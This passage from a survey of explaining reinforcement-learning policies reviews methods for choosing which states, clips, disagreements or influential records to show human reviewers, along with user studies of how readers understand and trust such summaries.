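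Exact scores are feasible to compute over short windows, but finding all the smallest sets of sufficient features is intractable. Saulières and colleagues look for only one such set and check a sample of states to find it. The resulting predicates are approximate, although the score for each one is exact.

### The four states compared

| State | Worst mistake | Smallest mistake | Random action | Random action, counting visits | Share of successful runs | Forward responsibility |
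|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 0.1 | 33.4 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

No state comes first on every score, and each ordering suits a different question. An auditor who wants to know where an error would do the most harm can use the worst mistake, which ranks B and D first. A clinician who sometimes departs slightly from the recommended treatment needs to know where a second option is acceptable. The smallest mistake shows that there is room for one in D but not in B. A manager preparing for next year wants to know which states successful cases normally pass through, so A and C matter most, even though C involves no real decision.

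D is the best place for extra supervision if the aim is to reduce the average loss from random errors, because it has a dangerous action and is visited often. The same score ranks B equal to A, so the rare disaster doesn't stand out.

Beside each state, a modeller could print both the loss from the worst mistake there and the share of runs that visit it. B would then be labelled "100, 1%" and C "0, 100%", and readers could decide which number they care about. Combining the measures into a single number would bring back the disagreement, because people would disagree about how to weight them.

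### When the action values are wrong

Scores that use learned action values can miss the states a reviewer most needs to see. Suppose the agent has never learned that the second action in B is disastrous and values it at 9 instead of −90. The gap between the best and worst actions in B falls from 100 to 1, and B's score drops to the level of A's. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical.

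They argue that people can turn this weakness to their advantage. Someone who knows how to drive can look through the car's critical states, notice that red lights are missing and refuse to use the car. This requires the reader to think of red lights without seeing one, and it requires a fairly complete list. If a summary shows only ten states, a reader can't tell whether red lights are missing because the agent undervalues them or because they ranked eleventh.

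Pouget and colleagues rank states using only the outcomes of simulated runs, so they can detect that a decision matters even if the agent's action values don't show it. But the states they rank highest are those where the policy does better than the default. If the policy drives through red lights and the default would stop, using the default improves the outcome, so the state falls to the bottom of the ranking. Someone looking for mistakes should read the bottom as well as the top.

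With a complete MDP, a computer can calculate every action value exactly, so the remaining risk is that the model is wrong. The otter study used three assumptions about predation, and the best time to introduce otters depended on which one was true. A modeller could calculate the scores under each assumption and mark the states whose rank changes most. A manager would then know which scores to distrust until someone has measured how many abalone the otters eat.

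## Choosing which states and transitions to show a reviewer

A list of the highest-scoring states can be a poor summary, because neighbouring states tend to have similar scores. If the worst mistake in the otter problem is to leave an empty bay without otters, the top ten states may all be nearly empty bays that differ slightly in abalone density, and a reader would learn only one thing from all ten. A program that fills a short summary therefore has to consider what it already contains. The modeller also has to decide what readers should be able to do after reading the summary.

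### Keeping the highest scores, and keeping them apart

Amir and Amir's program, HIGHLIGHTS, goes through simulated runs of a policy step by step and keeps a shortlist of k states. It scores each state by the gap between its best and worst action values. A state joins the list if there is room or if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state, which it then replaces. A single state gives a viewer little context, so the program stores a clip of the steps around it. For agents playing a version of Pac-Man, they ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each, covering the 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and the ten steps after it.

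Once the program adds a state, it waits 50 steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap. This means it can miss a higher-scoring state when danger builds up gradually. Suppose the lowest score on the list is 10, the current state scores 12, and a state twenty steps later scores 100. The program adds the state that scores 12 and skips the one that scores 100. The clip ends after ten steps, so it doesn't show the later state either. The shortlist is therefore only roughly the k highest-scoring states. Amir and Amir process the states as they occur to save time and memory, and say that the method would also work on stored runs, where a program could look for the peaks.

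Their second program, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, deals with near-copies. It finds the state on the list that is most similar to the new one and compares the new score with that state's score instead of the lowest. Suppose the list has room for three otter states and contains these:

| State | Otter level | Abalone level | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 85 |
| R | 9 | 8 | 40 |

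The next simulated state has otters at level 1, abalone at level 3 and an importance of 88. HIGHLIGHTS replaces R, which has the lowest importance, and the list then consists of three bays with hardly any otters. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first measures the distance from the new state to each state on the list, which is 1 for P, 1.4 for Q and 9.4 for R. P is the closest, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state's importance with P's, which is 90. It rejects the new state because 88 is lower, and R stays on the list.

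The rule can stop a near-copy from displacing a different state, but it doesn't remove near-copies already on the list. Suppose a bay with otters at level 1, abalone at level 9 and a score of 60 comes up next. It is unlike anything on the list, but the nearest state, P, at a distance of 7, has a higher score, so the program rejects the new bay and keeps both P and Q. A program that chose all three states together could keep P, R and the new bay. Amir and Amir suggest a similar approach for future work, in which a program would find the smallest summary that meets a set requirement, such as covering the state space.

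### Reconstructing a policy from examples

A reader may want to work out what the policy does in states that the summary leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the k pairs of state and action, T, that maximise

ρ(π̂(T, M), π),

where π is the policy, M is a model of how the reader generalises from examples, π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a reader would infer from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

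The program chooses what to show using one of two models of the reader. In the first model, the reader imitates, predicting for each new state the action shown for similar states. The program adds one state at a time, always the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in other states. In the second model, the reader infers the rewards that would make the shown actions optimal, then plans for those rewards. The program picks short trajectories that together rule out as many wrong rewards as possible.

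The table shows how often simulated readers of each kind predicted the right action in states they had not seen. The two problems are a simulator of HIV treatment with four possible drug combinations and a grid of 81 squares in five colours, each with its own reward.

| Summary built for | HIV: imitating reader | HIV: reward-inferring reader | Grid: imitating reader | Grid: reward-inferring reader |
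|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reader | 89% | 44% | 63% | 20% |
| Reward-inferring reader | 76% | 91% | 24% | 91% |

A summary built for the wrong reader can be nearly useless. On the grid, picking one of the five actions at random would also be right 20% of the time. Lage and colleagues chose these summaries because they showed the pattern, though averages over 75 repetitions mostly showed it too. The grid summaries also contained 24 states for 81 squares, and no one could show that share of a large policy. People in their study reasoned in both ways, so a modeller can't safely assume either.

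### Showing where two policies differ

Separate summaries of two policies may be little help to someone choosing between them. Two good policies probably act alike in the states where mistakes do the most harm, so their summaries will look alike even if the policies differ in many other states. *I Don't Think So* describes a program called DISAGREEMENTS that runs both policies in the same simulation. One policy chooses the actions. Whenever the other would choose a different action, the program lets it take over for five or ten steps, records where it ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the first policy. The two policies later swap roles, because the policy in control determines which states the simulation reaches.

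To rank the disagreements, the program rescales each policy's action values to the range 0 to 1. It values an end state by adding the two policies' estimates, and scores a disagreement by the difference between the two end states' values. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 for the leader's end state and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other, the score is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If two cars overtake on different sides and end up in the same place, the score is 0, even if each policy gave the other's choice a low value.

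But the score can also be 0 when the disagreement matters a great deal. Suppose a cautious car ends up in a slow lane, which its own policy values at 0.9 and the fast car's policy values at 0.3. The fast car ends up in a gap between two lorries, which its own policy values at 0.9 and the cautious car's policy values at 0.3. The two values for each end state add up to 1.2, so the disagreement ranks last. Yet *I Don't Think So* gives the choice between safer and faster cars as a reason for comparing policies. Ranking disagreements by how much each policy prefers its own end state would bring such cases to the top.

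The program also finds only disagreements that occur in the simulated runs. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) instead uses an adaptive search of many possible scenarios to find informative contrasts between robots.

### Demonstrations that depend on the reader's answers

The summaries above are the same for every reader. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, choose each demonstration according to what the reader seems to have understood. Their example is a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing a patch of mud equals three moves. In the first demonstration, the robot makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud, so the reader can infer that the penalty is at least two moves. In the second, a detour would take four extra moves and the robot drives through the mud,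 so the penalty is at most four. (The picture shows two patches of mud, so the robot's choice fits this penalty only if the direct route crosses just one.) The reader then has to predict the robot's route in a new layout. After a wrong answer, the program shows the right route, gives another demonstration of the same point and tests the reader again.

The program tracks what the reader believes by keeping a large set of possible beliefs about the rewards, each with a weight. Suppose there are only three, that the penalty for mud is one, three or five moves, and that they start with equal weights. Suppose also that the program multiplies a belief's weight by 0.1 whenever it conflicts with the evidence. The first demonstration conflicts with a penalty of one and the second with a penalty of five, so the belief in a penalty of three then has 83% of the total weight. If the reader now predicts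 a detour of four extra moves, that answer conflicts with penalties of one and three. The beliefs in three and five then have 48% of the weight each, so the program has a reason to show again that the penalty is less than four moves.

Lee and colleagues assume that the reader knows everything about the problem except the size of the rewards. That is reasonable for a robot on a map, but a fisheries manager may be as unsure about how otters affect abalone as about the rewards. The manager could then misread a demonstration because they have the biology wrong, and the program would attribute the mistake to a wrong belief about rewards.

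Reconstruction, comparison and teaching can lead to selections with no states in common. Suppose the otter population has nine levels, and the policy introduces otters at levels 1 to 3, enforces anti-poaching at 4 to 6 and controls otters at 7 to 9. A reader who copies the action of the nearest example can reconstruct the whole policy from levels 2, 5 and 8. If a rival policy differs only by introducing otters at level 4, a summary of disagreements shows level 4. If a test reveals that a reader expects enforcement at level 7 but gets everything else right, the next demonstration should be level 7.

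### Records that decide an estimate

All these programs need a policy that somebody can run or query. A hospital may have only records of what its doctors did, and may want to estimate from them how well a different policy would work. This is called off-policy evaluation, and a few odd records can decide the result. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find those records and show them to an expert. They define the influence of a recorded transition j as

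I(j) = v̂(without j) − v̂,

where v̂ is the estimated value of the policy. They divide the size of I(j) by the size of v̂ and flag the transition if the result exceeds a threshold, which is 5% in their experiments.

Their main estimator values an action in a given state by finding recorded transitions with the same action and a similar starting state, then averaging their rewards plus the discounted estimated value of what follows. If four such transitions are worth 10, 10, 10 and 30, the estimate is 15. Without the last one it would be 10, so that transition has an influence of 33%. If there were 39 transitions worth 10 instead of three, the one worth 30 would have an influence of 4.8%, just below the threshold. A transition is influential if the policy would take the same action, the transition leads to an unusual total reward, and few similar transitions exist.

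Recalculating the estimate once for every record would be far too slow with large data sets, so Gottesman and colleagues derive formulas that give each record's exact influence without refitting. They also save the expert's time. When an unusual sequence of transitions leads to a high reward, removing any one of them often has the same effect as removing them all, so the expert needs to see only one.

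If no transition exceeds the threshold, the estimate appears reliable, though Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could still be wrong in other ways. If the program flags some transitions, an expert judges whether each is typical of what would happen. When one is not, the analyst can reject the estimate, remove the record and recalculate, or limit the result to starting states that don't depend on it. No expert is needed when an influential transition leads to a state where the records contain nothing similar to the policy's next action, because the data then can't support an estimate at all.

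A simulator of tumour growth illustrates the different outcomes. The policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months, then none until month 30. The true value is known because the data are simulated.

| Simulated data | Flagged transitions | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Enough patients | None | Under 1% |
| Too few patients | A sequence that ends where similar records run out | 38% |
| Some random variation | Several, all close to the expected course | 8% |
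| Extreme outliers | Several that depart sharply from the expected course | 23% |

In the last two rows, an expert would have to tell the typical patients from the odd ones. Gottesman and colleagues argue that a doctor could do this easily, but they describe no test of this on the simulated patients.

The researchers worked with an intensive-care doctor on real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The evaluation data contained 346 patient histories with 6,863 transitions. Each state had 29 clinical variables, and each of the 16 actions paired one of four dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of four dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy recommended the action doctors had taken most often in the 50 most similar states. The program flagged six transitions, and the paper describes two of them in detail.

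In the first, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody gave treatment. This single transition had an influence of 29%. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and afterwards, so the doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant dip. In the second, a patient suddenly deteriorated but received treatment only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. The team replaced the low reading with the last normal one and moved two fluid treatments one step earlier. After these corrections, neither transition was influential enough for the program to flag it.

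This is a good use of an expert's time, since six records took the place of nearly seven thousand. But it doesn't show that the corrected estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the policy's true value. An expert who can see which way a record moves the estimate might be quicker to fault inconvenient records, so it would be sensible to hide the direction.

The method can also miss an error that occurs many times. Suppose ten of 40 similar records contain the same time-stamp error, which gives each of them a value of 30 instead of 10. The estimate is then 15 instead of 10, but removing any one of the faulty records changes it by only 2.6%, so the program flags none of them. To catch such errors, an analyst would have to remove records in groups, for example all those from one ward or one device.

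The flagged records depend on the estimator too. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same simulated patients, the five most influential patient histories differed for each. A list of influential records therefore shows the weak points of one estimator's calculation, and a reviewer who wants to judge the data as a whole would need lists from several estimators.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) also select records for review, but they pick whole episodes in which the new policy would probably have led to a substantially different outcome. A doctor can compare the predicted outcome with what happened to the patient. Gottesman and colleagues point out that this method doesn't identify which part of the episode the doctor should examine.

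### What changed while the software was learning

A policy learned by trial and error keeps changing during training, and a reviewer may want to know when and how. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) describes a program that uses transitions recorded throughout training to divide the states into regions and the training period into time windows. Each window has its own small Markov chain, which the reviewer can compare with the others.

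The program places the boundaries where they bring out the differences most clearly. It measures these with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

H(Σ ρ(i) J(i)) − Σ ρ(i) H(J(i)),

where J(i) lists the shares of all transitions in period i that go from each region to each other region, ρ(i) is the weight of the period, and H is entropy. The divergence is the amount that a single transition reveals, on average, about which period it came from. Suppose two periods have equal weight. In the first, 80% of transitions stay in a low region and 20% go from low to high, and in the second the shares are reversed. The divergence is 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if the shares were the same in both periods, and 1 bit if no type of transition occurred in both.

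The program begins with one region and repeatedly makes the single-variable cut that most increases the divergence. It stops when no cut would increase the divergence by more than a set amount, then divides the training period into windows in the same way. For an agent that learned over 750 episodes to reach a goal in a maze with two walls, the program produced 12 regions and ten windows. The program had no map of the maze, but its first and third cuts fell exactly on the walls because the agent's ability to get past them changed so much. The chains also show setbacks, such as in the sixth window, when one transition near the upper wall briefly became common because the agent kept getting stuck there.

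As a check, a second experiment used a simulated lunar lander that acted at random for 250 episodes and then learned for another 250. All the window boundaries fell in the second half, as they should have, since the policy didn't change in the first.

The program is designed to leave out whatever stays the same. Eight of the 11 cuts for the lander concerned sideways position or speed, because gravity largely determined the vertical motion throughout. If the lander had made the same dangerous mistake in every episode, the program would have had no basis for drawing a boundary around it. The method suits a reviewer who already knows the earlier policy and wants to know what an update has changed. It doesn't require software that learns, so a conservation agency could use it to compare population records from before and after a new management plan.

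### Summaries written by a language model

Clips and graphs leave the interpretation to the reader. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) have a language model describe the pattern in words. They run an agent for 50 episodes in a small grid world, and a rule-based program turns every observation and action into a sentence. From this log, the language model writes ten summaries of the agent's policy. Another program represents each summary as a point, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. They keep the summary that is fifth closest to the centre, because they consider those nearer the centre too general and those further away too specific. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, the language model wrote that it followed the wall on its right, a pattern that a viewer would have to piece together from many clips.

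The summaries may leave out something important or contain something false, and Admoni and colleagues checked for both. Six graduate students with experience of training such agents watched videos of about two minutes and wrote their own summaries, with three students reviewing each of the six agents. To measure omissions, Admoni and colleagues split the students' summaries into points and gave the model's summary 1 for each point it contained, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.81. To measure errors, the students used the same scale to judge the points in the model's summary that they had not made. The average across all the points in the model's summary was 0.82, and the averages for individual agents ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

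Admoni and colleagues conclude that there was little invented content. Their one example of this is a claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three students rejected. But with an average of 0.82, nearly a fifth of the possible credit was missing, which is a lot for a document an auditor might rely on. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now well out of date, so current models may do better or make different mistakes.

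When checking the model's statements, the students could have rejected a true one about something they hadn't seen, because they had two minutes of video while the model had a log of 50 episodes. They could also have accepted a false one because it sounded plausible. The measure of omissions depends heavily on who does the checking. For one agent, the model's summary scored 0.50 against one student's points and 0.92 against another's. The measure also doesn't count behaviour that neither the students nor the model mentioned.

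A program can check some claims by counting, without an expert's opinion. One summary gave the length of an episode as 15 to 25 steps, and the agent's average over 500 episodes was 20.25. An auditor could ask for a count like this beside every sentence, such as how often the agent turned towards the nearest key when it saw one. The auditor would then see which sentences nobody can check by counting, such as the one about checking for walls.

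### Letting the reader ask

Readers can also choose the situations themselves. Amir and Amir mention earlier systems that let people ask a robot why it turned left at a certain point, or look up how it would behave in states they specify. A tool like this is easy to build for a solved MDP. A manager could enter 300 otters and an abalone density of 0.2, and the tool would return the recommended action, the values of the alternatives and the likely states next year.

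*Summarizing agent strategies* argues that a summary saves readers the effort of specifying many queries. More importantly, people can ask only about situations that occur to them. Huang and colleagues' driver, who notices that red lights are missing from a list of critical states, can resolve the doubt by asking to see one. A summary is more useful for a danger the driver would not have thought of. Summaries and queries therefore work well together. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which a mixture of demonstrations chosen by the program and by the reader worked best. Admoni and colleagues propose letting readers ask a language model questions, which would be convenient, but each answer would need the same checks as a written summary.

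### Extreme moments and ordinary behaviour

A collection of critical moments misrepresents what a policy normally does. An accident that happens in one of 50 simulated games can fill one of HIGHLIGHTS' five clips. A viewer who takes the clips for a fair sample will think such accidents are ten times as common as they are. Amir and Amir recognise the problem and recommend that summaries convey how likely each state is.

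A label such as "1 game in 50" under the clip would do this easily. The modeller can also add a clip of ordinary behaviour. For each time window, Bewley and colleagues pick the episode whose transitions have the highest average log-probability under that window's chain. This favours episodes in which the most likely transition happens at every step, so the chosen episode may be smoother than most real ones. Adding a few random episodes would also show the usual variation.

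The influence of whoever sets the criterion is harder to deal with. In the earlier example with states A to D, a two-state summary would contain B and D if the modeller ranked states by the worst mistake, and A and C if the modeller ranked them by their share of successful runs. Two honest modellers could therefore summarise the same policy with no states in common, and a dishonest one could choose the ranking that hides a weakness. Changing the distance measure in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would also change the selection, and few readers would think to ask about it.

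No criterion is neutral, but a reviewer can make the choice of criterion harder for a developer to exploit. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares summaries that each use one of six criteria with a longer summary that includes one example for each. A mixed summary gives the developer less room to choose a criterion that suits them. The reviewer can also pick the criterion after the developer has handed over the policy, and ask for some runs drawn at random, which the developer can't steer. However, a small random selection will usually miss rare failures, as will a graph built from sampled runs.

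## What studies with readers have found

A program can pick the highest-scoring states, or reduce a policy to ten nodes, without anyone testing whether people learn from the summary. Most studies with readers have tested summaries of software agents that play games or drive simulated cars. These studies set readers quite different tasks, and a summary that helps with one task may not help with another.

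### What a test can measure

The three-group otter policy changes its action at 200 otters and again at 3,500. The most direct way to test a summary of this policy is to describe a state the summary didn't show, such as a bay with 4,000 otters, and ask readers what the policy does there. A tester can also show readers two policies and ask which is better, or ask about behaviour over time, such as whether a bay that starts empty will ever need otter control. The tester can check whether readers notice mistakes by planting one, such as making the policy introduce otters into a full bay, and counting how many readers object.

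Trust is harder to score, because more trust isn't always better. Suppose eight of a policy's ten recommendations are good. A reader who accepts all ten makes two mistakes, while a reader who rejects the two bad recommendations and one good one makes only one mistake. The second reader trusts the policy less, but that trust is better calibrated, meaning that it is higher when the recommendations are good.

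The easiest method is to ask readers how well they understood, but their ratings can rise without their performance improving. Someone who has read only "introduce otters when there are few" may feel they understand the policy perfectly, because the sentence doesn't indicate that anything changes at 3,500. Fluent wording or a familiar layout can also make a summary more pleasant to read without making it more informative.

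Performance can also improve when people's ratings of their own understanding do not. In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested their program for teaching people how a robot chooses its routes. They analysed data from 204 people in three equal groups. The first group saw demonstrations chosen in advance. The second also took tests and saw the right answer after each mistake. The third got the full program, which added demonstrations and tests on whatever they had misunderstood. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in new layouts. The score was regret, the reward lost by taking the predicted route instead of the best one. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and 0.24 with the full program. The full program cut regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, with the same median number of demonstrations and tests. The groups did not differ significantly in how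 well they thought they understood the robot.

The same ratings did reflect how hard the problem was. People rated their understanding 3.90 out of 5 for a delivery robot and 3.34 for a harder problem with a skateboard, and their regret was higher on the harder problem. Everyone tried both problems but was taught in only one way, so they could not compare it with another.

Accuracy scores also need to be compared with guessing. If a policy enforces anti-poaching measures in 90% of the test states, a reader who always predicts enforcement scores 90% without understanding the policy.

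### The main tests of summaries

The table reports p-values and effect sizes. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. An effect size, d, is an average difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Test | Readers | What readers saw | Task | Result |
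|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Pong | 72 | A win rate, or critical states with or without a planted error | Rate trust; say when to take over | Only a wrong action lowered trust significantly |
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 60 | Critical states, random states or a one-minute video | Say when to take over from two policies | Only readers of critical states took over significantly more from the worse policy |
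| *I Don't Think So*, Frogger | 74 | DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS | Pick the better agent | DISAGREEMENTS better for all three pairs |
| *I Don't Think So*, driving | 45 | Both | Say which trait is stronger in which agent | DISAGREEMENTS better for one pair of two |
| Luss and colleagues | 32 | Strategic states and decision-tree rules | Identify the agent's goal | Strategic states better, p = 0.01 |
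| *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, driving and Pacman | 127 and 159 | HIGHLIGHTS or random states, with or without reward bars | Rank the agent's priorities | Bars helped in both; HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman |
| Lee and colleagues | 204 | Demonstrations, with or without tests and extra teaching | Predict routes | Full program cut regret by 43% |
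| Admoni and colleagues | 192 | Text from a language model or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Match a summary to an agent | No significant difference |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | 20 | Joint task orders and separate graphs | Answer questions about a team of robots | 4.25 against 3.1 correct out of 6, d = 0.96 |
| Boggess and colleagues, explanations | 21 | Explanations with and without uncertain conditions | Predict what the robots do | d between 2.16 and 2.96 |

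### Critical states and misplaced trust

In 2018, Huang and colleagues tested whether readers react to faults in a list of critical states. Participants judged a policy for the video game Pong in one of six conditions of about twelve people each. One group learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games. The others saw states that the policy supposedly treated as critical. Their list was either flawless or had one deliberate error: it omitted an important state, included an unimportant one (in a mild or an obvious version), or showed the paddle moving the wrong way.

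Only the list with the wrong move lowered trust significantly compared with the flawless list. Readers of the list with the missing state rated the policy no lower than readers of the flawless list did, and were somewhat but not significantly more inclined to take over from it. Yet the case for such lists assumes that people will notice omissions, for example that a driver will notice when red lights are missing from the list. With a dozen people per group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Huang and colleagues suggest that people may give a policy the benefit of the doubt in such a simple game. Readers of the flawless list were too cautious. Almost half would have taken over in a critical situation similar to one where they had just seen the policy act correctly.

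The driving test used two trained policies that crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states from each policy chose to take over more often from the worse one (p = 0.001). For people who had seen random states or a one-minute video, the difference was not significant. Trust ratings were also higher for the better policy, but not significantly.

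Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states help people calibrate their trust. However, their analysis combined seven traffic situations, and the worse policy is known to fail in only some of them. Well-calibrated readers would take over only in those situations. The combined result shows that readers were warier of the worse policy, but it doesn't show whether they knew where it would fail. Readers who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either policy, so the method increased trust in the worse policy as well.

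### Telling two agents apart

*I Don't Think So* reports that Amir and Amir's original work on HIGHLIGHTS and a later study by Huber and co-workers both found that the clips help people judge what an agent can do. Its own preliminary experiment found the clips useful for comparing agents of very different skill at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river.

The main Frogger test used three reasonably good agents, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to pick the better agent in each pair. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog leaping between logs. Each summary had only five clips, so one odd clip made up a fifth of what people saw. People who saw clips of disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs.

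However, DISAGREEMENTS differs from HIGHLIGHTS both in the moments it selects and in showing the two agents on the same screen rather than in separate videos. Researchers could separate these effects by starting both agents from the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects and showing them side by side. The right answer is also doubtful for the two weaker agents, because their scores differ by only 10% and are averages of just ten games.

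The driving test shows how much a result can depend on a few clips. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for one pair of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of a car trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other car was rewarded for using. For another pair, the DISAGREEMENTS clips showed one car with an empty lane ahead, which made it look fast and inconsiderate. Generating several summaries of each agent would show how much of a result is due to chance. Neither test found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

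### Priorities and goals

Clips show what an agent does but not which rewards it expects. Huber and co-workers tried to fill this gap with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that an agent's decision depends on, but the maps added little to people's understanding. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* replaces the maps with bars that split each action's value by type of reward. If speeding up has a value of 12 for a simulated car, the bars might show 8 for speed, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right.

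Participants saw important states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states drawn at random from recorded runs, as videos or as still images with bars. They then judged which of two rewards the agent cared about more, or whether it was indifferent. The bars helped participants in both games. Without bars, participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS states than with random ones in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not in driving. With bars, the choice of states made no significant difference overall, partly because the bars come close to giving the answer. The researchers accept that the method may have suited the task too well. The choice of states would probably have mattered more if the task had been to find a dangerous state.

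When the agent's preferences were close, many readers did no better than guessing. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. People ranked the two preferences correctly 55% of the time with both HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with random states and bars, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random states alone. In Pacman, at most 31% of any group recognised that one agent preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills. Pacman participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS without bars did much worse than those who saw bars, but were about as satisfied.

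Luss and colleagues come closer to comparing highlighted states with a reduced policy. They showed participants with technical backgrounds two kinds of explanation for a small Pacman game. One showed strategic states, which the policy tends to pass through. The other gave five decision-tree rules, with boards marking where Pacman, the ghost and the pill could be. For each explanation, participants chose whether the agent was trying to eat the food or hunt the ghost, or said they couldn't tell.

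Participants identified the goal correctly significantly more often with strategic states than with rules. They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule explanations. If "unclear" answers were counted as wrong, part of the difference in accuracy may come from participants declining to guess. The task also favoured strategic states, because they are themselves intermediate goals. Rules specify which action to take, so they might well have done better if participants had been asked to predict the next move.

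### Text that readers prefer

In 2025, Admoni and colleagues compared their language model's text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Participants first watched a two-minute video of an agent unlocking a door in a grid world, then read the text and watched the clips. They rated the text higher on every scale, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent.

Each person then got a summary of an agent, either as text only or as clips only, and picked the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. The abstract's claim that the texts "match or surpass" the clips is stronger than this result supports. If the groups were equal in size and the true success rates were 60% and 75%, a test with 192 people would detect the difference only about six times in ten. On one question,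 readers of the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

The participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. Several said that it explained why the agent behaved as it did, while the clips left them to work this out. But the language model was given only a log of observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in its text were its interpretation of that log. An agent may turn at a corner because of a quirk in its training, and a plausible but wrong reason would mislead readers while making them feel better informed.

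### Questions about a team of robots

In tests published in 2026, Boggess and colleagues scored people's answers to questions about cooperation. In the first test, 20 people recruited through university mailing lists used two kinds of summary of a robot team. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. The older kind was a separate graph for each robot, with its most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. This can mislead readers because the most likely sequences for the individual robots may not occur together.

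The new summaries came from Hasse diagrams, but readers saw tables of who did what and lists of ordering rules instead of the diagrams. The improvement from 3.1 to 4.25 correct answers therefore shows that the information and its layout together helped readers, but not whether people can read Hasse diagrams.

Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness, even though they learned their scores before giving the ratings. Boggess and colleagues suggest this was because people were more familiar with the flowchart style of the old graphs. If so, telling people their scores is not enough to make their ratings match their performance.

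In the second test, 21 people read short explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't, or what they do next, and then made predictions. The new explanations included uncertain conditions, while the older ones listed only conditions that were certain. The new explanations improved predictions with very large effect sizes, and all seven ratings rose as well. Part of the reason is probably that the older method was designed for single robots and could leave out conditions involving other robots. The improvement may therefore be due more to the weakness of the older method than to the readability of the new one.

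### Readers who approve faulty rules

The clearest negative result comes from a test by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), who had no new method to promote. In *STL*, they studied signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about behaviour over time, such as "reach the flag within ten steps and never touch an opponent". They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic as interpretable, none of which had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

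In one study, 62 participants judged rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. In each of 30 cases, they had to decide whether the rule was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. If it wasn't, they had to say whether no plan could obey it or some plan that obeyed it could lose. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

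People approved rules too readily. They usually judged valid rules correctly (d = 0.82) but were usually wrong about rules that allowed their team to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor could make the same mistake with a policy graph by following the most likely path to a good outcome and ignoring the other arrows.

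Readers' accuracy did not differ significantly between formulas, indented English text and decision trees, though they liked the English best. Rules with fewer symbols or less nesting were not significantly easier. This is only weak evidence against the idea that shorter descriptions help, because the longest rule had 49 symbols and there was a slight trend in favour of simpler rules.

Accuracy rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. In an earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues cite, students taking a course on a different formal notation recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. This suggests that readers can know what the parts mean without being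 able to work out what follows from them.

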